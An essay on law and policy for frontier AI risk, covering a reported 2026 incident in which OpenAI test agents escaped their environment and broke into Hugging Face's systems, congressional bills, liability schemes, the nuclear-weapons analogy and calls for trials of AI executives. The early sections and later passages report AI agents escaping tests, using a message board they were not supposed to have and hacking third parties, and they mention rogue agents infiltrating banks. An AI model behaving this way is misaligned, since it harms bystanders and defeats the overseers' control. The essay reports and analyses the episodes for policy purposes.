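In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated and published its findings on 26 August, calling the episode a "warning shot". Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently and found that around 1,200 agents had used a message board they were not supposed to have and around 700 had joined the attack, as Slabe reports. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found three intrusions that nobody had noticed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

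No regulator had to approve the test, and OpenAI may not have had to report what happened. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, two lawyers, reviewed the new state laws in Lawfare and concluded that arguably none required a report. California's law, for example, counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Arnold has since called for compulsory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents, according to LawAI, the research institute where he works.

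Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. This made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also paid Hugging Face.

Criminal law did not clearly fit either. The offences that might apply under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, require someone to have intentionally accessed the computer or intended the damage. An engineer who told the agents to attack Hugging Face would have committed a crime, but nobody had told them to. The agents are not legal persons, so a court cannot convict them. An American company is responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, but this rule also requires a human being with a guilty mind. Slabe calls the conduct "criminal in substance" but out of the law's reach.

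State attorneys general used existing laws. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and on 24 August Alabama subpoenaed the company under the state's consumer protection laws. Attorneys general can use those laws to obtain documents, but the laws mainly protect customers, and Hugging Face was a bystander rather than a customer.

### The bills in Congress

By early December Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's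 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists loss of control as one, without mentioning injury. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a critical safety incident.

*The FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would require the largest developers to hire an outside verifier, licensed by the government, to judge whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptable. The risk would count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed it, so a developer that expected enormous benefits could justify considerable danger. The verifiers would depend on the companies for work, and victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct.

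The secretary of commerce could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would then have to show that the evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. A company that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for ten years.

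This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could therefore no longer use export controls for that reason, though it might still use them to keep a model from a particular foreign country.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately would be much harder for the government to use than the FRONTIER Act. Officials would have to prove imminent danger to a court before they could halt training, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they issue the order first and the company goes to court afterwards. The delay could matter a great deal if the model were already attacking other computers.

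Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November she published an outline that would let stronger state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may go ahead without Obernolte, and the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

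The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar emergency power. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and one that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It might not have applied to that breach, because it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, while the agents in the breach used an unreleased model and escaped from a test (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

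The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, addresses the gap in criminal law more directly. Anyone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop such conduct. Murphy said the bill would make heads of AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

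OpenAI both developed and ran the agents in July, in a test designed to prompt models to find ways of breaking into computers. The company could hardly have argued that it had no reason to know what they could do, so a trial under the Hawley and Murphy bill would have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable. However, "had reason to know" is close to negligence, which is a low standard for sending an executive to prison.

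The prospects for all of these bills are uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. If he vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

### Why a company may not fear a disaster it cannot pay for

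If officials cannot stop a dangerous model, the threat of liability for the damage might make a company more careful. That threat is limited by how much the company can pay.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to make $2 billion from releasing a model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will cause $125 billion in damage. That is about the cost of Hurricane Katrina, according to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025). The expected damage is $125 million. The company could pay the full $125 billion if the damage occurred, so it has a reason to take all of the harm into account.

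If the possible disaster is as costly as the coronavirus pandemic was to the United States, which Friedman puts at $16 trillion, the expected damage is now $16 billion, eight times what the company would earn from the release. But the company cannot lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $500 million, and its expected gain from releasing the model is $1.5 billion. It would also refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger completely, even though the safeguard would save the public $16 billion in expected damage. Doubling the cost of the disaster would not change the company's calculation.

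Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". A real company would be less careless than the sums imply, because bankruptcy would be terrible for its managers and most of them would not want to kill anyone. But the threat of damages still gets weaker, relative to the harm, as the possible disaster grows.

### Making developers pay without proof of fault

A person injured by an AI system can already sue its developer for negligence, but has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult when experts disagree about what reasonable care is. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the system caused the harm.

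Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the way they treat keeping wild animals. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay when it mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was. Under that rule, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face for any damage in July, whether or not its test environment was secure enough. Companies would also have a reason to look for precautions that no judge would have thought to require.

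Strict liability alone does not help with disasters that are too big to pay for. In a 2024 paper on using tort law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, Weil proposed adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking a much larger one. Suppose a company's way of testing agents carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $16 trillion disaster, which averages $1.6 billion a year, and a 1 in 10 chance each year of a minor break-in. If courts added $16 billion to the damages for each break-in, an amount the company could afford, it would expect to pay $1.6 billion a year, the same as the average harm it was imposing on everyone else.

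Punitive damages based on the risk of a catastrophe are the most direct answer to the problem, but a jury would have to estimate that risk, and nobody knows how to do so reliably. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the victim's actual loss, which would rule out a $16 billion award for minor damage unless legislators or judges found a way around the limit.

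The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability only for very large harms, including 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own or unexpectedly. If one company trained a model and another modified it, victims could claim the whole amount from either, and the two would then split the cost according to their contributions. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

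The bill exempts businesses and individuals who only use a model, as well as passive investors and directors who do not manage its development. It also cancels contracts that shift the cost to customers. This makes clear whom victims can sue, but the bill begins to apply at roughly the size of disaster where companies may start to run out of money, and it would not have helped Hugging Face.

### Making rivals share the cost

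Friedman proposes that when an AI company cannot pay all the damages it owes, its competitors should pay the rest. Each would contribute according to how risky it was, using a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. American states already have a similar system for insurance companies, in which the surviving insurers cover claims against one that fails. Nuclear reactor operators also contribute to a common pool after a serious accident.

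If five companies worth $500 billion each shared liability for the $16 trillion disaster, victims could collect up to $2.5 trillion instead of $500 billion, which is still less than a sixth of the damage. The more important effect may be that the other four companies would have a strong reason to object to one company's dangerous release. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, they would together expect to lose $2 billion from a release that earned them nothing. They also know far more than a regulator about which practices are dangerous.

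A company might take greater risks if it knew its rivals would pay part of the damages. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals would pay only after the company responsible had run out of money. He adds that companies without enough money to pay already take risks at other people's expense, and that under his scheme those risks would fall on competitors, who could do something about them.

Competitors who supervise each other might also agree to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law. Hawley has rejected any such exemption, and private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring.

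### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe thinks damages are not enough, because they move money between two parties without condemning what happened. He proposes a new corporate crime based on a 2023 British law, under which a large organization commits an offence if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit. The organization escapes conviction if it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

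For AI, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would have a defence if it could prove that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing or materially contributing to such harm. Nobody would have to prove what any employee, or the AI, had intended.

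OpenAI would probably have met both elements in July if the threshold was low enough, since it had built the agents and was running them itself. The trial would have been about the test environment and the reduced safeguards, and the court would have heard the evidence in public.

Slabe considers two alternatives. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat a company's AI like an employee, making the company responsible for any crimes the AI committed. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's precautions would then make no difference, and that courts would still have to find a guilty state of mind somewhere. He rejects the second alternative, strict criminal liability, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the meaning of a conviction and discourage useful work. He is more cautious here than the Supreme Court, which in *Dotterweich* and *Park*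 upheld the convictions of company presidents who had not taken part in the violations.

His proposed offence would let a court order a company to withdraw a model or to reform under supervision, which a fine alone cannot do. But prosecution would be possible only after harm had occurred, so the offence would work best if small accidents came before large ones. Only the company could be convicted, so Ferencz's complaint that settlements let executives go free would also apply here.

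### Limiting liability instead

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, from early 2026, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it.

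The bill's thresholds are close to those in the Future of Life Institute's model act, which would make the same companies pay automatically. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Protecting companies in return for published safety plans could be fair if someone checked the plans. Without such a check, a merely negligent company would owe nothing for a hundred deaths and would have less reason to be careful about large disasters than about small ones.

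Many people who would not go as far as SB 3444 still worry that heavier liability or regulation would slow useful work. A company earns only part of the benefit when its model helps find a cure, so if it had to pay for all the harm its models caused, it might do too little of this work. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors, and that industry standards that grow out of experience adapt better. The trade group CCIA estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is tax revenue that CCIA, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption.

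The other worry, raised in RANE's analysis, is that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals an advantage in developing and selling competing models. This is a good objection to sudden bans on selling a model abroad, since foreign customers can buy another one. It is weaker against liability for actual harm, because a careful company would rarely have to pay. A law like the Future of Life Institute's would also apply to a Chinese developer whose model harmed Americans, though collecting damages in China would be harder.

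### The lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a consumer rights organization, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

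California's main law of this kind bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. It suits the case because a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it, so the plaintiffs do not have to identify a crime or wait for a catastrophe. A judge can order a company to stop the practice but cannot award damages. One test that California courts use weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. The executives' warnings are strong evidence of harm, and their lawyers will presumably respond that AI might cure diseases.

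The plaintiffs face some obstacles before a judge gets that far. A private party can sue under this law only if it lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an advocacy group can qualify by diverting staff time and other resources to fight the practice, which may be enough here. The companies can also argue that the legislature considered the danger when it passed SB 53 and chose to require openness rather than impose a ban. Judges are often reluctant to decide economic policy questions that legislators have already addressed, and this one would be exceptionally large for a single court.

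An order from a San Francisco court would not bind a developer in China, but it would bind all five defendants at once, so none of them could object that it had to stop while the other four continued.

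## Whether the comparison with nuclear weapons holds, 2023 to 2026

American law forbids private companies to own atomic bombs but lets them train AI models without a licence, although several AI company leaders have compared their technology to nuclear weapons. People who want stricter rules often point to this contrast. Their argument works only if the two technologies are alike in the ways that matter for control, which many nuclear policy specialists doubt.

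### A weapon no company may own

*We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, an August 2026 essay by Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO who has written about arms control for decades, begins with the fears of the people who build AI. Dario Amodei had written that the most powerful systems may soon be less like cars or aeroplanes, which inspectors and engineers can keep reasonably safe, and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Daalder asks why governments hardly regulate such systems. No company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon. Civilian nuclear work needs licences and international inspections, and a drug company has to run years of trials even if a rival is about to beat it to market.

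This is mainly a charge of inconsistency, so it does not depend on Amodei being right. If a government believes him, it has reason to treat his models like nuclear material; otherwise, it should tell the public why it doesn't believe him.

Daalder's remedy is less convincing. He wants governments to own and control the most dangerous AI, and suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, though he admits this sounds outlandish. Some people expected the company's share sale to raise a trillion dollars, about five times the EU's annual budget. The American government would also be unlikely to allow the purchase, since in June it had barred foreigners from using one of Anthropic's models.

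He also says the Baruch Plan failed because it asked the United States, the only country with the bomb, to give up its advantage. But the United States had proposed the plan and the Soviet Union refused it, whereas with AI the leading power is refusing.

On 8 October 2026 Peggy Noonan, a columnist for The Wall Street Journal, attacked the comparison in "Sam Altman Is No Oppenheimer", which Mint reprinted. She called the two undertakings "polar opposites". She argued that the US government started and supervised the bomb project, and hurried because invading Japan might have caused millions of casualties, whereas private companies started and funded AI without government oversight or a war to justify the rush. She added that only a few of the Manhattan Project's scientists had feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, while "all of AI's inventors and leaders" admit that AI may bring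 disaster. She thought they resembled Dr Frankenstein more than Oppenheimer.

Noonan is right about who started each project, but she exaggerates the rest. Some leaders are not worried. *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. There was also little public oversight of the bomb. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, and most of Congress never knew.

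Private companies also helped make the bomb. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont didn't own the plutonium or decide how the army used it, whereas an AI developer owns its models, decides who may use them and keeps the profits. The two cases differ more in who owns, controls and profits from the technology than in whether private companies are involved.

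### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Academic researchers have used the comparison for years, mostly to look for policies to copy or avoid. Hatz, who works on peace and conflict at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 of their studies in 2025. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and followed up the references. She included studies that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, and left out those that made no recommendations or barely discussed a nuclear case.

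The studies dealt with four problems. Some looked at the early years, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible and tried to control it. Toby Ord, for example, found that Soviet spies had penetrated even Los Alamos, and concluded that an AI project could not count on secrecy to gain time for safety work at the last minute. Others studied rivalry between states. In one model, investing in safety could increase the danger, because companies would feel confident enough to release less mature systems. Others considered international agreements, and newer ones drew on the regulation of nuclear power stations.

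Hatz's central finding is that much of the work comparing AI with nuclear technology does not need the two to be similar, although critics usually object that they are too different to compare. Theories of deterrence give researchers precise terms for describing how AI rivals behave, including how they differ from the superpowers. Failures such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings. Because governments once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, equally radical proposals for AI are easier to discuss.

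This is a sensible defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that the lessons are correct. Hatz selected studies that drew lessons from the comparison, so naturally they found it useful. A failed plan is also a useful warning only if the two cases are similar enough to expect the same failure again.

### Counting uranium and copying software

The most common objection to the comparison is that inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. A former nuclear war planner wrote in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) that "AI has no plutonium." Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*,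 companies want their models to spread because that is how they make money.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that making a model is a physical process, though the finished model may be intangible. He projected that the largest training run in 2030 could draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of the biggest nuclear power stations. The AI supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of sensitive nuclear equipment that exporting countries have agreed to control, while only one to three companies handle each of many steps in making AI chips.

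Belfield's reply works for training but much less well for what happens afterwards. It also assumes the most capable models will keep needing the most computing power. He concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed that. Hidden chips are also harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive.

Governments can guard a bomb after they have built it. Gibbons's essay *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026) uses the American military's term for this, "surety", meaning that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control. An AI company's business, however, depends on giving millions of people access to its product. Even unreleased models were poorly protected in 2024, when Belfield wrote that no developer could reliably keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services. If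 control is much harder after release, the nuclear comparison supports checking a model before and during its training, when inspectors can still examine the data centre.

A related objection is that AI has many ordinary uses. Nuclear technology has some too, and governments regulate small research reactors more lightly than power stations. Belfield would similarly apply strict rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

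The comparison is difficult because a single AI model can do both useful and dangerous work. The fuel in most nuclear power stations is not enriched enough for a bomb, but a model that finds security holes for a bank to fix can find the same holes for a thief. AI Frontiers adds that a country's first bomb changes its position immediately, while each new model is somewhat better than the last, so there is no obvious point at which a treaty should apply.

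Experts also disagree about the danger itself. The first test in July 1945 showed that an atomic bomb worked, but nobody has built an AI system that could kill everyone, and some experts doubt that anyone will. Belfield hopes independent tests will settle more of this disagreement than argument can, though the tests can't show how likely extinction is.

*Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre on international security, suggests that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide. The article warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind the worst moments of the arms race. Nuclear winter is also a good comparison because it has never happened and scientists working from models still disagree about how bad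 it would be.

### Waiting for a Hiroshima

In September 2026 the magazine Foreign Affairs published a critique of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The authors argued that AI had not had an event like the bombing of Hiroshima, which turned fear into political action. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had escaped from their tests that year, but the damage was small and remote from most people's lives, so the authors doubted that it would create lasting pressure for oversight. They also thought it was too dangerous to wait for something worse.

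Hiroshima did less for international control than this suggests. Diplomats discussed the Baruch Plan within a year of the bombing but did not reach an agreement. The non-proliferation treaty came into force a quarter of a century later, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. Congress did create a domestic regulator within a year, and Hiroshima made that much easier.

Foreign Affairs also argues that people remember the nuclear record too kindly. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb cost too much, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to get the bomb, and did. China and France did not join the non-proliferation treaty until 1992. The peace also depended partly on luck. During the Cuban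 missile crisis, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

The record may be even worse than the article suggests. The article says that Israeli air strikes destroyed the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, but Iraq's programme continued in secret.

Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar facts. It argues that only nine countries have nuclear weapons mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages, decided not to build them and kept to that decision. On this view, whether most countries think cheating is worthwhile matters more than whether inspectors can stop a determined cheat.

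Restraint is harder to achieve with AI than with nuclear weapons, because even a country that never intends to fight gains from better models. But a model that its makers cannot control is of little use, and a government that believed this might hold back out of self-interest.

### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate hearing that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the agency was founded during a tense phase of the Cold War, so rivals can set up such a body without trusting each other. The UN secretary-general and the Pope also called for an agency for AI that year, but nobody had worked out in detail what it would do.

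Belfield, then at Cambridge and now at Google DeepMind, did so in 2024. The table shows which nuclear institution each part of his plan would copy. The last row comes from other researchers whom Hatz reviewed.

| Nuclear original | Version for AI | Function it would copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | Approval of the largest training runs | The company has to show that a run is safe enough before it starts |
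| IAEA standards | Standards from an International AI Agency | Common rules, so that countries do not undercut each other |
| IAEA inspections | Remote monitoring and audits of data centres | Finding training runs that nobody declared |
| IAEA help with peaceful uses | Shared access to models, skills and computing power | Giving countries a reason to join |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secure Chips Agreement | Only countries that follow the rules may import advanced chips |
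| Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946 | International control of the most dangerous AI work | Taking that work away from companies and individual states |

Monitoring would not have to reveal a company's secrets. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

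Countries would still have to agree on how much checking to allow. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the United States wanted a nuclear test ban to include seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union would accept three. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. Both continued to test underground. An AI treaty might likewise start with the large data centres that satellites can see, but it would miss companies that found a way to train dangerous models in smaller ones.

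Belfield argues that most assessments consider the IAEA remarkably successful. But the agency has the least power over the strongest countries. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only voluntarily, and each has a veto in the Security Council. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most frontier AI developers. An AI agency with the same powers would police the countries that are not building the most dangerous systems. To be useful, it would need powers over the United States and China that the IAEA has never had.

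Neither government seems ready to grant them, and the White House rejected new global institutions for AI in September 2026. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, the nuclear policy specialists LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is the more urgent and harder task. The timing of events in 1946 supports their view, because Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act while talks on international control were failing. Most of Belfield's plan also depends on national regulators who could make a company stop, so a country would need them even if no international agency ever existed.

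### Oppenheimer and the missing president

Truman said he told Oppenheimer that the blood of the bomb's victims was on the president's hands, and he had at least ordered its use. Nobody above Altman or Amodei has a comparable role. They raise the money, choose which models to train and decide when to release them, which gives them much of the power that Oppenheimer, Groves and Truman held separately in 1945.

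Private initiative therefore makes AI leaders more answerable than Oppenheimer for how their technology is used. He could have refused to build the bomb, but he couldn't have decided where the army dropped it. He is more to blame in another respect, because he knew the bomb was meant to destroy a city and sat on the panel that saw no acceptable alternative to using it, while AI developers are risking harm that they do not want.

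Gibbons compares AI chief executives with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters choose presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers may refuse their illegal orders, while AI executives answer mainly to investors. Gibbons admits that the checks on presidents may not work well in practice, and impeachment probably could not stop a launch that takes minutes. Releasing a model takes weeks or months, so requiring a second person's consent would be much easier than for a nuclear launch.

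Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that there was "probably too much" responsibility on the people leading AI, but saying so does not transfer any of it to others. When no public body decides how much risk is acceptable, the company has to decide, and it then answers for that judgment as well as for its engineering. Altman made such a judgment in October 2026 when, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), he said the world should accept some bad things, including hacking and fraud, in return for AI's benefits.

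Other critics blame the state. Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, asks whether Americans in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise venture capital and sell nuclear weapons to the United Arab Emirates and Procter & Gamble. His joke criticizes the people who would have allowed this as much as Oppenheimer. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their moral character instead of regulating their companies. Noonan's column is open to this criticism, since much of it is about whether Altman is honest.

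The state is also at fault because its officials have heard the warnings. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in October 1939, and a government committee on uranium met within days. AI leaders have been publicly asking governments for rules since 2015. The American government of 1945 is answerable for how it used the atomic bomb, while today's is answerable mainly for letting companies take a risk it knows about.

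Nuclear history is a much better argument for an independent regulator, like the one Congress created in 1974, than for government ownership. Gibbons recalls that Einstein came to see signing the letter as his biggest regret. The government he had helped to alert bombed two cities, and by the 1980s governments owned about 70,000 nuclear warheads. A government that owned the best AI models would probably want weapons too. The US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some military uses of its models, though courts found the label unlawful.

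The state's failure does not excuse the developers, but the American government can hardly claim that it was powerless, since it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. A reader who commented on Daalder's essay pointed out that governments also license the banks that hold the executives' fortunes and could freeze those fortunes overnight, though that would be a drastic way to regulate an industry, and unlawful without good grounds.

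## The call to put AI leaders on trial

Some critics want AI executives to stand trial. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, predicts something like the Nuremberg trials after an AI disaster. The economist Dean Baker thinks prosecutors could charge executives under ordinary criminal law.

### Elmore's "Berkeley trials"

In her 2026 essay *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore imagines what would follow a "warning shot", a disaster big enough to alarm everyone but small enough to survive. She thinks hoping for one is ghastly and waiting for one is too dangerous. She expects that people would respond by stopping AI development and then turning on those who had led it, perhaps in "Berkeley trials", named after the city across the bay from OpenAI and Anthropic.

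Elmore thinks the companies have been "writing their own prosecution from the beginning", because their leaders have repeatedly talked about the danger and gone ahead anyway. She adds that they publicly ask for regulation while privately lobbying against it, and that they keep weakening their safety commitments. After a disaster, this would look like a pattern of reckless endangerment.

She expects the leaders to plead that there can be no crime without law, and points out that this plea failed at Nuremberg. She also expects what she calls the "Anthropic Defense", that "the counterfactual made me do it", because China or another rival would have gone ahead. She thinks this replaceability argument will sound as lame as the plea of following orders, and that it lets a company aim no higher than "a tick above their worst competitor".

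The title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help build it. Elmore says some people fear being left out of a future that superintelligence controls, but never worry about what might happen to them if the world stopped AI instead. She wants them to worry about that too.

She is probably right that people would demand trials, but convictions are less certain. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in labour camps, but the designers of the flawed reactor were not tried. Three former executives of the company that owned the Fukushima plant in Japan stood trial for negligence after the 2011 accident. A 2008 calculation made for the company had shown that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant. A Tokyo court still acquitted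 them in 2019 because it did not think the forecast behind that figure was reliable enough, though that forecast was far more specific than a warning that AI might kill everyone.

Elmore is too confident about "no crime without law". She writes that the concept of crimes against humanity appeared only after the Holocaust, but Britain, France and Russia had used the phrase in 1915 about the massacres of Armenians. More importantly, murder was already a crime everywhere. The Nuremberg Charter gave mass murder a new name and a new court, but a court that punished someone for training an AI model would be criminalising an act that was lawful at the time. The rule is also firmer now than in 1945, since the Rome Statute includes it, and the US constitution bans retroactive criminal laws. A prosecutor would almost certainly need an offence that existed before the disaster.

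### Baker and the drunk driver

Baker believes such offences exist. Writing for the progressive news site Common Dreams, he calls criminal liability the simplest way to deal with AI companies. He wants sensible regulation but does not trust the Trump administration to provide it or prosecute in the public interest, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits.

Baker imagines disasters short of extinction. An AI system might hack into a city's traffic controls and cause fatal crashes, falsify data from a drug trial, or scramble a bank's records beyond repair. Each is extremely unlikely, he writes, but so many such disasters are possible that one will probably happen before long.

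He compares the executives to drunk drivers, who know they are making an accident much more likely. If companies test AI without proper safeguards, he wants the people in charge to face prison and the loss of their money. He says the purpose is deterrence, not revenge.

The comparison with drunk driving conflates two crimes, driving over the alcohol limit and hitting someone while drunk. The first is an offence even if nobody is hurt. Legislators have set no such limit for AI tests, so an executive whose careless test hurts nobody has usually committed no crime. Baker's examples are closer to the second crime.

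His case is good when people die, because the *Model Penal Code* treats a reckless killing as manslaughter, so the prosecutor in the traffic example would not have to prove that anyone meant to hack the system. Ford's acquittal over the Pinto shows that such cases are still hard to win. Like the attack on Hugging Face, the bank example would be harder to prosecute because the federal hacking law requires intent.

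Legislators could make prosecution easier with laws that don't mention AI. Slabe, who as a policy adviser led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, notes that company officers there can go to prison for up to 25 years when negligence causes a death at work.

Some state officials are already moving in Baker's direction. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a consumer protection suit that seeks to hold Altman personally liable for harm from ChatGPT, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). Uthmeier had already opened an investigation of OpenAI and widened it to cover possible criminal charges. He has also asked the court to block development by the company, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). A law he has proposed would punish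 corporations, according to Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

In November, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. This resembles Baker's bank example, but an investigation may not lead to charges.

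### The comparison with Nuremberg, point by point

The table compares the men whom the Allies tried after the war with AI leaders on trial after the kind of disaster Elmore describes.

| Point | Defendants after 1945 | AI leaders after a survivable disaster | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Many deliberately took part in murder, plunder or forced labour | They wanted to avoid a disaster | No |
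| Victims | Millions of people, already dead or enslaved | Those the disaster harmed; today there are none | Only after a disaster |
| Knowledge | Prosecutors had to prove it from files and witnesses | The leaders announced the danger, but in general terms | Partly |
| Coercion | A dictatorship with secret police | Rivals, investors and fear of China | Yes, and the AI leaders' excuse is weaker |
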